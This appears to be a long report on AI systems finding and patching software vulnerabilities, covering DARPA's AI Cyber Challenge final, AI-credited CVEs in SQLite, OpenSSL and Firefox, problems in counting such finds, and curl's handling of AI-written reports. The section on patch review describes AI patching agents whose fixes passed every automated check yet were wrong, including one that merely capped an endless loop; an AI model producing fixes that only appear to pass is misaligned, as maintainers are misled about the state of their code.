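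Random alterations seldom produce a valid image file, so the library may reject most of the altered files before they reach the flaw. Atlantis addresses this with symbolic execution, an older method that turns the conditions in the code into equations and solves them to find an input that satisfies the conditions. It also has language models read the code and write scripts that generate suitable files. The models write scripts because they are bad at producing exact data directly. Team Atlanta's *BGA* gives the example of a model that gets the number wrong when writing a long run of A's but can easily write a line of code that produces the right number. The fuzzers then alter the generated files, and even a file that fails to trigger the flaw can give them a better starting point.

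When an input causes a crash, the manager reproduces the crash in a copy of the organizers' environment and checks that the earlier version doesn't crash on the same input. It also compares the functions involved with those in previous crashes to remove duplicates. Like XBOW's validators, these checks use ordinary code, but a crash is much easier to confirm than most flaws in a website.

The manager then submits the proof and requests a patch. Atlantis has eight patching agents, all built on language models, that look for the cause in the code and write a repair. Ordinary tools rebuild the library, rerun the crashing input and run the project's tests. If a patch fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. Atlantis stops at the first patch that passes, submits it and bundles it with the proof.

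The finalists therefore relied on language models to write patches, but used them alongside older tools to search for flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer with no language model on the same 63 flaws. It found 34 of them: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The finalists found 22 of the flaws it missed, 15 of them in delta scans.

Those 22 are 41% of the planted flaws the finalists found, a rough estimate of how much language models added to the search. The fuzzer had the advantage of running only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. But some finalists had improved their older tools, which may account for a few of the 22. Taesoo Kim, Team Atlanta's leader, told The Record that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go".

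### The results

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first reported a total of 70 planted flaws, which put the rates at 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction to 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%. The announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they identified.

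No single system matched the combined total. The table leaves out duplicate submissions, and its counts of correct proofs and patches are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' accuracy rates.

| Team | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 of 37 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 of 24 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 of 63 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 of 60 | 153.7 |
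| Shellphish | 28 | 11 of 11 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 of 4 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 of 3 | 9.6 |

Kim and colleagues count Team Atlanta's 43 proofs as covering 43 of the 70 known flaws, but some of those proofs were probably for real flaws rather than planted ones. The fourth-placed team, which now works as FuzzingBrain, says six of its 28 proofs were for previously unknown flaws.

DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of analyzed code is far larger than the combined size of the 24 projects in the scored tasks, which is about 9.6 million lines by Zhang and colleagues' counts. DARPA presumably counted a project again for each task based on it. Wireshark alone, with 4.9 million lines, appeared in seven tasks.

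In his presentation *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, program manager Carney reports that the average time to a patch was 45 minutes, down from two hours in the 2024 semifinal. He does not say whether this was measured from when the task arrived or from when the system found the flaw. He puts the finalists' total spending at about $359,000, or $152 per successful task.

In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The improvement since then doesn't measure progress in AI alone, because the organizers also changed the tasks and the rules.

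### Six days without human help

The final is the clearest public case of AI systems working autonomously on real software. People had built the systems and tested them in three unscored rounds, but could not intervene once the scored round began. The systems could reach only approved language models and the resources they needed to build software.

Nor could the teams' staff remove bad findings, as XBOW's and FireCompass's reviewers did on HackerOne. Theori's 43 incorrect patches are therefore on record.

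Nobody could restart a broken system either, and this affected the ranking more than skill at finding flaws did. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well at first, then stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug submitted almost as many correct proofs as the winner, but lost most of its patch points to a software error.

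Atlantis had problems too. It failed without warning on every task from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents. Before the contest, Team Atlanta had it identify test code by looking for "fuzz" in a file's path. In the last integration test, the team discovered that the organizers had added the prefix "ossfuzz" to project names. The team recalls that this nearly defeated the system, although none of the projects in the final had the prefix.

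Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have placed in the top three. The ranking is therefore good evidence of which systems could run unattended, but weaker evidence of which had the best methods.

### What the organizers had prepared

The final is less informative about how AI systems handle unfamiliar targets, because the finalists had the source code, a working build and a harness that could reach each planted flaw. In delta scans, they also knew which lines had changed. A hackbot on HackerOne usually has none of this. The organizers did not score the contest's five tasks that lacked a harness.

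Some planted flaws were also easy on purpose. Plain fuzzing could find most of those in Wireshark and two other projects, because the organizers wanted to test whether systems could patch flaws and tell them apart. A few were artificial backdoors with the word "flag" in the code, which a system could fix by deleting them. The contest did not test for flaws like the invoice flaw described earlier, since opening another customer's invoice doesn't crash anything.

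### What happened to the real flaws

The systems also found flaws that the organizers had not planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java. Maintainers had already found and fixed one of the C flaws. The systems produced 11 patches, all for Java.

Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues report 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the disclosures. None of these sources explains the differences, though later checks may have added findings or split some into several flaws.

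The fund had the security firm Ada Logics test every finding before any report went to a project, and the firm reproduced all 27. Not all of them needed a report or a fix. Some projects had changed the code in the meantime, probably because contest teams had sent them the harnesses, and these found the same flaws. OSS-Fuzz had already found one flaw that the affected project had not yet fixed.

Other findings were real errors but not security flaws by the projects' standards. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so an input that causes one does not count. These findings resemble the reports marked "informative" on HackerOne. Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 fell into each group, so it is unclear how many of DARPA's original 18 led to a fix.

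### What the released systems have found since

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, but many of the systems depended on the contest's infrastructure. A Georgia Tech laboratory therefore led the development of OSS-CRS, software that can run and combine the systems elsewhere. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. Developers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more, according to Woeste. She also reports that 42-b3yond-6ug found 22 new flaws, 12 of them in the Linux kernel and related software. She does not say how many the maintainers accepted.

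FuzzingBrain has the largest total, with 62 reported flaws in 26 projects by February 2026. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Its claimed false-positive rate is below 5%, but that is hard to verify while 19 reports remain unconfirmed. Some findings do not endanger users. Judging by their names, two of the six flaws in CUPS, a widely used printing system, were in its test code.

FuzzingBrain's language models wrote new harnesses for these projects instead of relying on organizers to supply them. The team chose the targets itself and favored projects with gaps in their existing fuzzing. It also checked each crash before reporting it, but does not say how much of the checking people did themselves. The targets were less prepared than the contest's, but the system may have had more human help.

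Patches still need human review. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the OSS-CRS team examined 630 AI-written patches by hand and judged 20–40% of them wrong, even though they had passed every automated check. Zhang and colleagues describe similar errors. Some agents limited the repetitions of an endless loop instead of fixing its cause. A patch for an image library stopped a crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors.

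## Vulnerabilities credited to AI in public advisories

The systems in DARPA's challenge also found real flaws, but some of these did not matter to the affected projects. A security advisory usually shows that a flaw matters to the project, because the organization that maintains the software confirms the flaw before publishing one. An advisory is therefore better evidence of what an AI system found than a press release from the system's developer.

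Advisories and CVE records from 2025 and 2026 support three such claims, at least in part.

| AI system | Software | CVEs | Severity | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google) | SQLite, July 2025 | 1 | High | A Google analyst "with assistance from Google Big Sleep" |
| AISLE's analyzer | OpenSSL, January 2026 | 12 | 1 high, 1 moderate, 10 low | AISLE employees, with no mention of AI |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Firefox 148, February 2026 | 22 | 14 high, 7 moderate, 1 low | Seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic" |

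### Big Sleep and SQLite

In November 2024, Google announced the first real-world discovery by Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws in code. The agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a small database engine used in phones, browsers and many other products. Google's researchers had been unable to find the error by fuzzing. According to SecurityWeek, the error was in a version that SQLite's developers had not yet released, so it put no users at risk.

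A second flaw, CVE-2025-6965, found in 2025, did affect released versions. Google announced that Big Sleep had discovered it and that until then it was "only known to threat actors". The CVE Program's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), however, lists the finder as "Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

Google, not SQLite's developers, wrote that credit. It assigned the CVE number and filled in the record, including the severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Google therefore credited the discovery to its agent in public but to an employee in the CVE record.

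The fairer version depends on how the search began. Stolyarov's group tracks attackers. If attackers already had the flaw, the group may have had clues about where to look, in which case people chose the code and narrowed the search before using Big Sleep. If Big Sleep found the flaw without a lead, the credit line understates its role. The record has a separate field for how a flaw was discovered, but Google entered "unknown".

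The record has been useful regardless of who deserves the credit. In October 2026, 15 months after publication, it gained entries for two Siemens industrial products that contain the flawed code.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

On January 27, 2026, the OpenSSL project published fixes for 12 flaws in its library, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE, a startup whose AI system searches code for flaws and proposes repairs, says it discovered all 12.

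*OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) rates only one of the 12 flaws as high severity. An attacker could use it to crash a program, and possibly to run code on the machine, by sending a malformed message. The attacker needs no keys, because the flaw takes effect before OpenSSL checks any. Most of the ten low-severity flaws can only crash a program. Several also require the victim to open a kind of file that normally holds private keys and that people rarely accept from strangers.

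In the advisory, Mraz names the people who reported and fixed each flaw. The reporters are AISLE employees, but the advisory does not mention AI. In AISLE's press release, published by AI Magazine as *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery*, co-founder Stanislav Fort says that AI discovered all 12 flaws and the company's researchers validated them. A count of AI finds based on the advisory alone would include none of them.

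According to AISLE, its staff chose a prominent target, checked the findings and sent the reports, including eight in December 2025. It is less clear how closely they directed the search. Fort's name appears on most of the reports, but that shows only that he submitted them.

Credit for the fixes is ambiguous in the same way. AISLE says OpenSSL used fixes recommended by AISLE's analyzer for five of the 12 flaws. The advisory credits AISLE employees with writing or co-writing those fixes.

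AISLE reported the moderate-severity flaw on September 11, 2025, and a researcher at another firm, Metadust, reported it independently on October 14. HackerOne would have treated the second report as a duplicate. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's permanent list, names both firms on one "Found by" line without the report dates, so they look like joint discoverers.

AISLE also reported six flaws that received no CVE numbers because OpenSSL fixed them before any release included the affected code. Like the flaw Big Sleep found in 2024, they are missing from CVE counts, even though catching a flaw before release is the best outcome for users.

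### Claude and Firefox

Mozilla (2026) lists 51 CVEs that it fixed in version 148 of its Firefox browser, released on February 24, and credits 22 of them to seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". The 22 include 14 of the 31 flaws that Mozilla rated high.

Anthropic's researchers used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages. Nine of the 22 flaws were in that engine, and the other 13 were in other parts of the browser, such as storage, audio and video. According to SC Media, people at Anthropic checked the first flaw and a fix Claude had written before filing a report. Mozilla then invited them to send later findings in bulk without that check.

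Mozilla's engineers therefore had to do the checking. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* explains that each report came with a minimal test case, a small input that triggers the flaw, so the engineers could quickly reproduce it. The number of reports still strained Mozilla, even though it is well staffed. It brought in several engineering teams and treated the reports much like a security incident, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

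The developer's staff did less work to report these findings than XBOW's staff did on HackerOne, where they had to vet every report. But people still directed the model. Axios reports that Mozilla asked the Anthropic team to "direct Claude to search for more", and the credit lists the seven people before the model.

The severity of the 22 flaws depends on who rates them. An article on Anthropic's finds by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known vulnerabilities, lists their CVSS scores. Eleven score 9.8, which is critical, ten score 8.8 and one scores 5.4. Mozilla rated none of them critical, and the one flaw it rated low has a CVSS score of 9.8. Mozilla's advisory contains no CVSS scores, so they probably come from an outside organization that knows much less about how Firefox works.

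The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* counts 90 bugs in addition to the 22 CVEs, so about one in five bugs received a CVE number. Many of the other 90 may have been ordinary programming errors with no effect on security, although the headline refers to over 100 vulnerabilities.

Mozilla's engineers then adopted the method themselves. They found dozens more vulnerabilities and fixed them in later updates, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). They built software around Anthropic's models on top of their existing fuzzing tools, which led to 271 fixed bugs for Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

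Adding 271 to a total of AI-credited CVEs would be wrong because Mozilla often groups many memory errors under one CVE number. Three of the 51 entries for Firefox 148 are groups like this, each credited to two or more people, with no count of the bugs included. If Mozilla grouped some of the 271 in the same way, those bugs would add only a few CVEs, perhaps with no mention of AI.

### How a CVE record can credit a tool

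These three credits differ partly because the CVE record format lets whoever fills it in write each credit as free text and choose whether to add a type from a fixed list of ten.

| Type | Who or what it describes |
|---|---|
| Finder | Whoever identified the flaw |
| Reporter | Whoever notified the software maker or the organization that assigns the number |
| Analyst | Whoever checked that the flaw is real or how serious it is |
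| Coordinator | Whoever managed the response |
| Remediation developer, reviewer or verifier | Whoever wrote, reviewed or tested the fix (three separate types) |
| Tool | A tool used to find the flaw |
| Sponsor | Whoever supported the work |
| Other | Anyone else |

The "tool" credit type could make vulnerabilities found by AI easy to count. But Google listed Stolyarov and Big Sleep together in one "finder" credit, when it could have credited Stolyarov as the finder and Big Sleep separately as a tool. A search for "tool" credits would miss this record, and a list of finders would include Big Sleep only as part of Stolyarov's entry.

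The format has no credit type for an AI system that worked alone, so a developer would have to call it either a finder, like a person, or a tool, like a fuzzer. It also has no field for how much people steered the search, so an agent that ran unattended for a week and a chatbot that explained one function to a researcher could both appear as "tool".

AI companies may soon write more of these records. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a special role that would let leading AI developers assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover. This could make credits to AI more consistent, but the developers would be describing their own systems' achievements, as Google did with SQLite.

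### Searching the credit lines

The most direct way to count AI-credited CVEs is to search the records for an AI developer's name. VulnCheck searched for "Anthropic" in April 2026 and found 75 records. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' add-ons for them, and the other 40 credited people connected with Anthropic, using five forms of credit.

| Wording of the credit | CVEs | Software |
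|---|---|---|
| Seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" | 28 | Firefox |
| Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | 9 | wolfSSL (8), NGINX Plus (1) |
| Nicholas Carlini "using Claude, Anthropic" | 1 | FreeBSD |
| Nicholas Carlini "from Anthropic" | 1 | wolfSSL |
| Two AISLE employees and one Anthropic employee | 1 | OpenSSL |

(Calif.io is an independent security firm. VulnCheck's text attributes ten CVEs to it, but the table in the same article shows nine.)

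A search for "Claude" instead of "Anthropic" would have missed the last two rows. A searcher would have to know that AISLE uses AI and search for it by name to include the 12 OpenSSL flaws credited to it. The method therefore finds only the developers that the searcher thinks to look for.

Similarly worded credits also cover very different amounts of human help. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw fully autonomously. The credit for that flaw names a researcher "using Claude" and doesn't mention Mythos. The credits for Firefox flaws have the same form, although people directed that search.

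### Adding up developers' lists

Developers know which vulnerabilities they found with AI, so their own lists can fill some of these gaps. AISLE counts 15 CVEs in OpenSSL: the 12 from January and three from 2025. Microsoft says MDASH, its system of more than 100 specialized agents, helped its researchers find 16 Windows flaws, four of them critical (Help Net Security, *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*).

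XBOW claims to have found three critical flaws in Microsoft software. Waisman (2026), in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, writes that Microsoft credited the company with one of them, CVE-2026-21536, in March. Krebs on Security (2026) also attributes this flaw to XBOW and gives its severity as 9.8. The flaw was in a Microsoft service, not in software installed on users' computers, and Microsoft fixed it without users having to do anything.

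A total based on such lists would combine stronger and weaker claims about the AI's role. Waisman says that XBOW worked autonomously, while Microsoft says only that MDASH "helped" its researchers. Developers also choose what to publish and have a commercial reason to count generously.

Adding the lists together would also count some flaws twice. The OpenSSL flaw in the last row of VulnCheck's table, CVE-2026-28386, could appear on both AISLE's list and Anthropic's. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, describes an OpenSSL flaw, probably the same one, that AISLE discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such duplicates will become more common as more companies use similar models to search the same important libraries. Getting a reliable total would require matching the lists by CVE number.

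### One company's finds, from candidates to CVEs

Anthropic's totals vary greatly with the stage at which findings are counted. In April 2026, the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. In May, it published a dashboard and a ledger of its findings. The ledger contains a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check the published details against it.

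Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, examined the figures nearly three weeks after the launch.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude identified | 23,019 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Listed as fixed | 27 |
| Listed with a CVE number | 14 |

A candidate is only a suspected flaw. Anthropic validated 467 candidates before reporting them and sent another 1,129 without validation at the maintainers' request. More than 21,000 candidates remained, some of which would have failed validation.

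The lower totals are also unreliable, because the ledger is incomplete. Garrity found that all 27 fixed flaws had CVE numbers, but the ledger listed only 14. Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published advisories, which matches neither figure. The ledger also left out the FreeBSD flaw, then the best-known Glasswing find.

A flaw marked "fixed" in the ledger was not necessarily fixed because of Anthropic's report. In several cases, the listed patch date is earlier than the report. Garrity suggests that the maintainers may have already known about the flaw, or that another researcher had reported it first. HackerOne would have called such reports duplicates, but the ledger does not list them separately.

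Anthropic later reported that the number of candidate flaws had grown to 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That rate is high for suspected flaws, but it covers only the 17% of candidates that were reviewed. If Anthropic sent the most convincing ones first, the rest will contain a larger share of errors.

Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 of the findings that went through outside review. It had sent another 3,225 directly, warning that these might contain false positives. Altogether, maintainers had received about 13% of the candidates. Anthropic says human review limits the rate.

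In July 2026, the CVE Program held a public forum on AI-enabled discovery that drew more than 700 registrations. According to the meeting notes (CVE Program, 2026), Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out that a finding becomes a CVE only after people have reviewed and coordinated it. A sudden rise in discoveries may therefore reach the catalogue months later, and a slow month may just mean that reviewers were busy.

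Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that 126 of the original 23,019 findings had led to published CVEs. Even this count calls for caution, because he does not explain how he matched CVEs to findings. Mozilla had fixed the 28 Firefox flaws on VulnCheck's list before Anthropic announced Glasswing. If the 126 include them, at most 98 came from Glasswing.

### Finds that the counts miss

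Some flaws found by AI are missing from the counts because the advisories credit a person or a company. OpenSSL's January advisory is the clearest case, since AISLE says that AI found all 12 flaws. Chrome's advisories may include many more such flaws. Google credited itself with only a handful of flaws in the advisories from late March and early April 2026, but the number rose to 16 on April 15, 21 on April 28 and 100 on May 5.

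SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* gives AI as the likely explanation, but the advisories list the flaws only as "reported by Google". Counting only flaws credited to AI would therefore exclude all of these, while counting every suspected case would include them all, even though some Google employees surely still find flaws in Chrome without AI.

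Google's threat intelligence group said in a study published on September 30, 2026, that public data undercounts AI-discovered flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Google has better information than most about how often these flaws go uncounted, although it also develops systems that find flaws.

Other finds have no CVE. They include the six flaws AISLE caught before release, flaws whose details the finder is keeping private until the maintainers have a fix, and nearly all flaws in individual companies' websites, such as those XBOW reported on HackerOne.

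### Finds that the counts inflate

Totals can also overstate AI's role. A count based on Google's announcement about SQLite would credit Big Sleep with the full discovery, even though the CVE record names a person as the finder and describes the agent's part as assistance. VulnCheck cites a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, as an example of a security researcher using AI to assist his work. That flaw belongs in a count of "AI-assisted" flaws but not in a count of flaws that AI found on its own.

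A tracker that separately records who chose the code, who steered the search and who confirmed the result would be better than one that only sorts these cases into AI and not AI. Credit lines rarely contain that information, so its maintainers would need the developers' cooperation.

A careless search can also count flaws in AI products as flaws that AI found. Almost half of the records that mentioned Anthropic concerned flaws in software for its models. Google's September study tracked more than 1,500 "AI-related vulnerabilities" disclosed in 2026. These are also flaws in products, such as agent software and model servers, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for the number of flaws that AI discovered.

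### The independent trackers and AI's share of all CVEs

The newest independent total, compiled by Garrity, is 1,061 vulnerabilities. He merged his own list of finds attributed to Anthropic with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries more widely. He uses the broad term "AI-assisted discovery", so the total does not show how autonomously the AI systems worked.

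*The AI Vulnerability Storm*, by Sonatype, a company that sells security tools for open-source software, gives a much lower figure of 60 to 65 public CVEs. Sonatype included only flaws for which an advisory or CVE record credits AI. It separately counted another 3,200 or more flaws that developers claimed to have found but had not yet disclosed. The difference between about 60 and 1,061 does not measure growth, because the two totals use different counting rules and cover different dates.

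Garrity's total of 1,061 would be about 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026. His report counts 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to be exploiting in that period, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published, which implies about 35,000 CVEs in all.

That percentage is only a rough guide. Garrity doesn't state the period that the merged list covers. If it includes finds from 2025, the share credited to AI in early 2026 was below 3%. Uncredited finds would raise the share of flaws that AI helped discover, but nobody outside the companies knows how many finds went uncredited.

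Garrity estimates that 45% more CVEs were published in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 11,000. Even if all 1,061 finds credited to AI were new in 2026, they would explain only about a tenth of that increase. Either AI found many flaws without credit, or most of the increase had other causes.

Help Net Security reports that the totals also rose without any new discoveries, because GitHub and VulnCheck both expanded their cataloguing and added old flaws that had never received numbers. VulnCheck therefore contributed to the growth that Garrity measures. At the CVE Program's forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that more organizations can now assign numbers, so more flaws enter the catalogue.

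Growth in CVE counts had also accelerated well before AI systems found many flaws. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a statistical model to monthly CVE counts since 2017 and finds that the rate of increase rose in October 2022. Comparing 2026 with a flat baseline would therefore attribute too much of the increase to AI.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, tracks changes in the number of serious flaws instead of relying on credits. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the monthly number of high and critical CVEs at a group of notable organizations rose to more than 3.5 times its previous record. The earlier acceleration cannot easily explain this jump, which suggests that AI's actual contribution is well above the credited 3%, at least among large software makers with access to the newest models.

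The timing alone does not prove this, because publicity about Mythos may have led companies to put more people on security or to publish fixes sooner. The severity scores are another weakness. Epoch AI's tracker of all CVEs, updated on November 21, 2026, uses the software maker's own score where one exists and an outside score otherwise. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 Firefox flaws from February as high, but 21 would count as high or critical if the tracker used the scores on VulnCheck's list.

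Total CVE disclosures have also kept rising since Garrity's report. Google's study reports 5,045 in January 2026, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. In June, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams forecast about 66,000 for the year. The July and August figures, added to the estimated 35,000 for the first half, bring the total to about 56,000. At that pace, it would have passed the forecast before the end of September.

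## Bug bounty programs that receive AI-written reports

CVE totals exclude reports that software projects read and rejected. One of the fullest public accounts of those reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. He has blogged about the quality of curl's security reports for years. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that he first complained about "AI slop", careless machine-written reports, and then closed curl's bug bounty. He dates the current "high quality chaos" from about March 2026.

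### The end of curl's bounty

Before the bounty closed, curl received three or four security reports a week and had collected almost 600 in just over six years, according to Stenberg. Seven experienced maintainers assessed them and sent a first reply within an hour on average. During 2025, the project received more and more slop reports, often about flaws that did not exist. In Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Stenberg complained that many of these took a long time to disprove.

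In January 2026, the project received seven reports within 16 hours. Stenberg wrote in the January 16 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, that some described genuine bugs but none a vulnerability. The project had already received 20 reports that year.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of the month and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. In February, Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and curl returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the bounty. Stenberg also listed what curl needs from a reporting system, including a way to block abusive users, limits on how many reports someone can send, and an "AI slop" label for counting such reports.

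Stenberg never opposed using AI to find flaws. LWN's *Open source security in spite of AI* reports that in his keynote at FOSDEM 2026, an open-source conference, he complained about poor reports but also described AI tools that had found flaws other tools missed. Curl's vulnerability records credit Joshua Rogers and Stanislav Fort with finding separate flaws. Both are employees of AISLE, the startup that found the OpenSSL flaws. Like OpenSSL's advisory, the credits do not mention AI.

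Maintainers care less about how a flaw was found than about how it is reported. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts from autumn 2026, Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, a small program that triggers the flaw, and a proposed fix. He argues that anyone who can't explain the problem in a few sentences doesn't yet understand it well enough to report it.

### Better reports, and more of them

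By April 2026, Stenberg had changed his assessment. He wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore," although almost every report now involved AI. The number of reports had doubled again, and the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from curl's own decisions. Without a bounty, people had less reason to send unchecked reports. But stronger models appeared at about the same time, and developers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in a poll that Stenberg ran. Curl's decisions cannot explain a change at those projects, so better models probably account for much of the improvement.

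In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg's post, quoted by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*. At one report a day, a 15% confirmation rate would produce about 55 vulnerabilities a year. That fits Stenberg's April estimate that curl might publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026, which would be a record. Version 8.22.0 fixed ten vulnerabilities, and version 8.23.0, released six weeks later on October 14, fixed 22 more.

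Few of these flaws were serious. Curl rates each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical instead of using CVSS scores. In May, Stenberg pointed out that the project had published no high-severity flaw since October 2023. Then, on September 15, Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, reported a memory error that she had found with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for flaws. A malicious server could in principle use the error to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Curl rated the flaw high, its third at that level since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. An attack would require many unlikely conditions and would probably just cause a crash, so curl did not rate the flaw critical.

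The curl maintainers found accurate reports harder to cope with than slop, because they had to fix the problems that accurate reports described. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and earlier posts, called this possibly their best decision in a long while. They had time to work on features again, and none of their paying customers suffered. He said nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited.

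From October 26, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. Over 90% of the reports from recent years had been below high severity, so the change covers nearly all reports. Public reports let more people help assess and fix a flaw, but also give attackers more time to exploit it before users can update. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws. He would have liked to dismiss some of them altogether, but a finder can appeal to the CVE Program, which may have another organization assign a CVE number.

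The new rule also distorts curl's record on HackerOne. If someone reports a low- or medium-severity flaw there, curl closes the report as "informative" and asks the finder to submit it again on GitHub. The finder earns no reputation from HackerOne for that report even if curl later confirms the vulnerability. Curl's share of valid reports will therefore be too low from late October on if it is calculated from HackerOne data alone.

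### Forty-five findings in one email

A curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's scanner at the end of October. On November 5, an automated email delivered 45 suspected vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs that the maintainers set aside for later. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg published the maintainers' verdicts on the 45 and compared them with the other reports of 2026.

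| Verdict | Anthropic's findings | Other reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 (11%) | About 15–16% in April |
| Ordinary bug | 36 (80%) | About 43% |
| Neither | 4 (9%) | About 41%, by subtraction |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%). It was much less reliable at determining whether the problem affected security. Stenberg concludes that the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

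The 11% also reflects a recent change at curl, which had raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. Earlier in the year, curl might have given CVE numbers to some of the 36 bugs. Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, and curl rated all five confirmed vulnerabilities low. Both sides therefore considered the flaws minor, and differed mainly on whether minor flaws should get CVE numbers.

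The proposed fix for one finding would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the very vulnerability the finding described. Some of the other fixes were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published his post.

The last row of the table is approximate because it combines figures from different times of the year and may include duplicates. Still, roughly four in ten of the other reports seem to have described neither a vulnerability nor a new bug. This is compatible with Stenberg's view that the slop has gone, because a person or an AI can describe curl's behavior accurately and still miss that the documentation warns about it. Stenberg calls this a common mistake.

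Stenberg says users had never run into the problems AI systems find. Many of these problems require combinations of options that no real application would use. He now wants to reject more reports of them, and says curl might leave Anthropic's program if its findings remain this trivial.

### Why the Internet Bug Bounty stopped

The Internet Bug Bounty, which served many open-source projects, stopped accepting new reports in March 2026. Funded by software companies and run through HackerOne, it had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) presents the pause, alongside the end of curl's bounty, as a response to the flood of AI reports.

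But the two programs had different problems. HackerOne (2026) paused new submissions from March 27 because, according to its notice, AI-assisted research had changed the balance between the flaws people find and the capacity of open-source projects to fix them. The notice does not mention false or careless reports. Those would have had little effect on the program's budget anyway, because it paid only after a project's maintainers had confirmed and fixed the flaw, published an advisory and named the finder.

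The program's payment split explains the problem better. The finder received 80% of each reward and the project 20%, so the program paid much more for finding bugs than for fixing them, just as finding them became easier. HackerOne said it would look for a structure that supported both finding and fixing bugs, and it continued to process the submissions it already had.

The pause also ended payments at Node.js, which had taken part since 2016 and has no budget for bounties. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes the decision to the lost funding, not to the quality of the reports. The project still accepts vulnerability reports.

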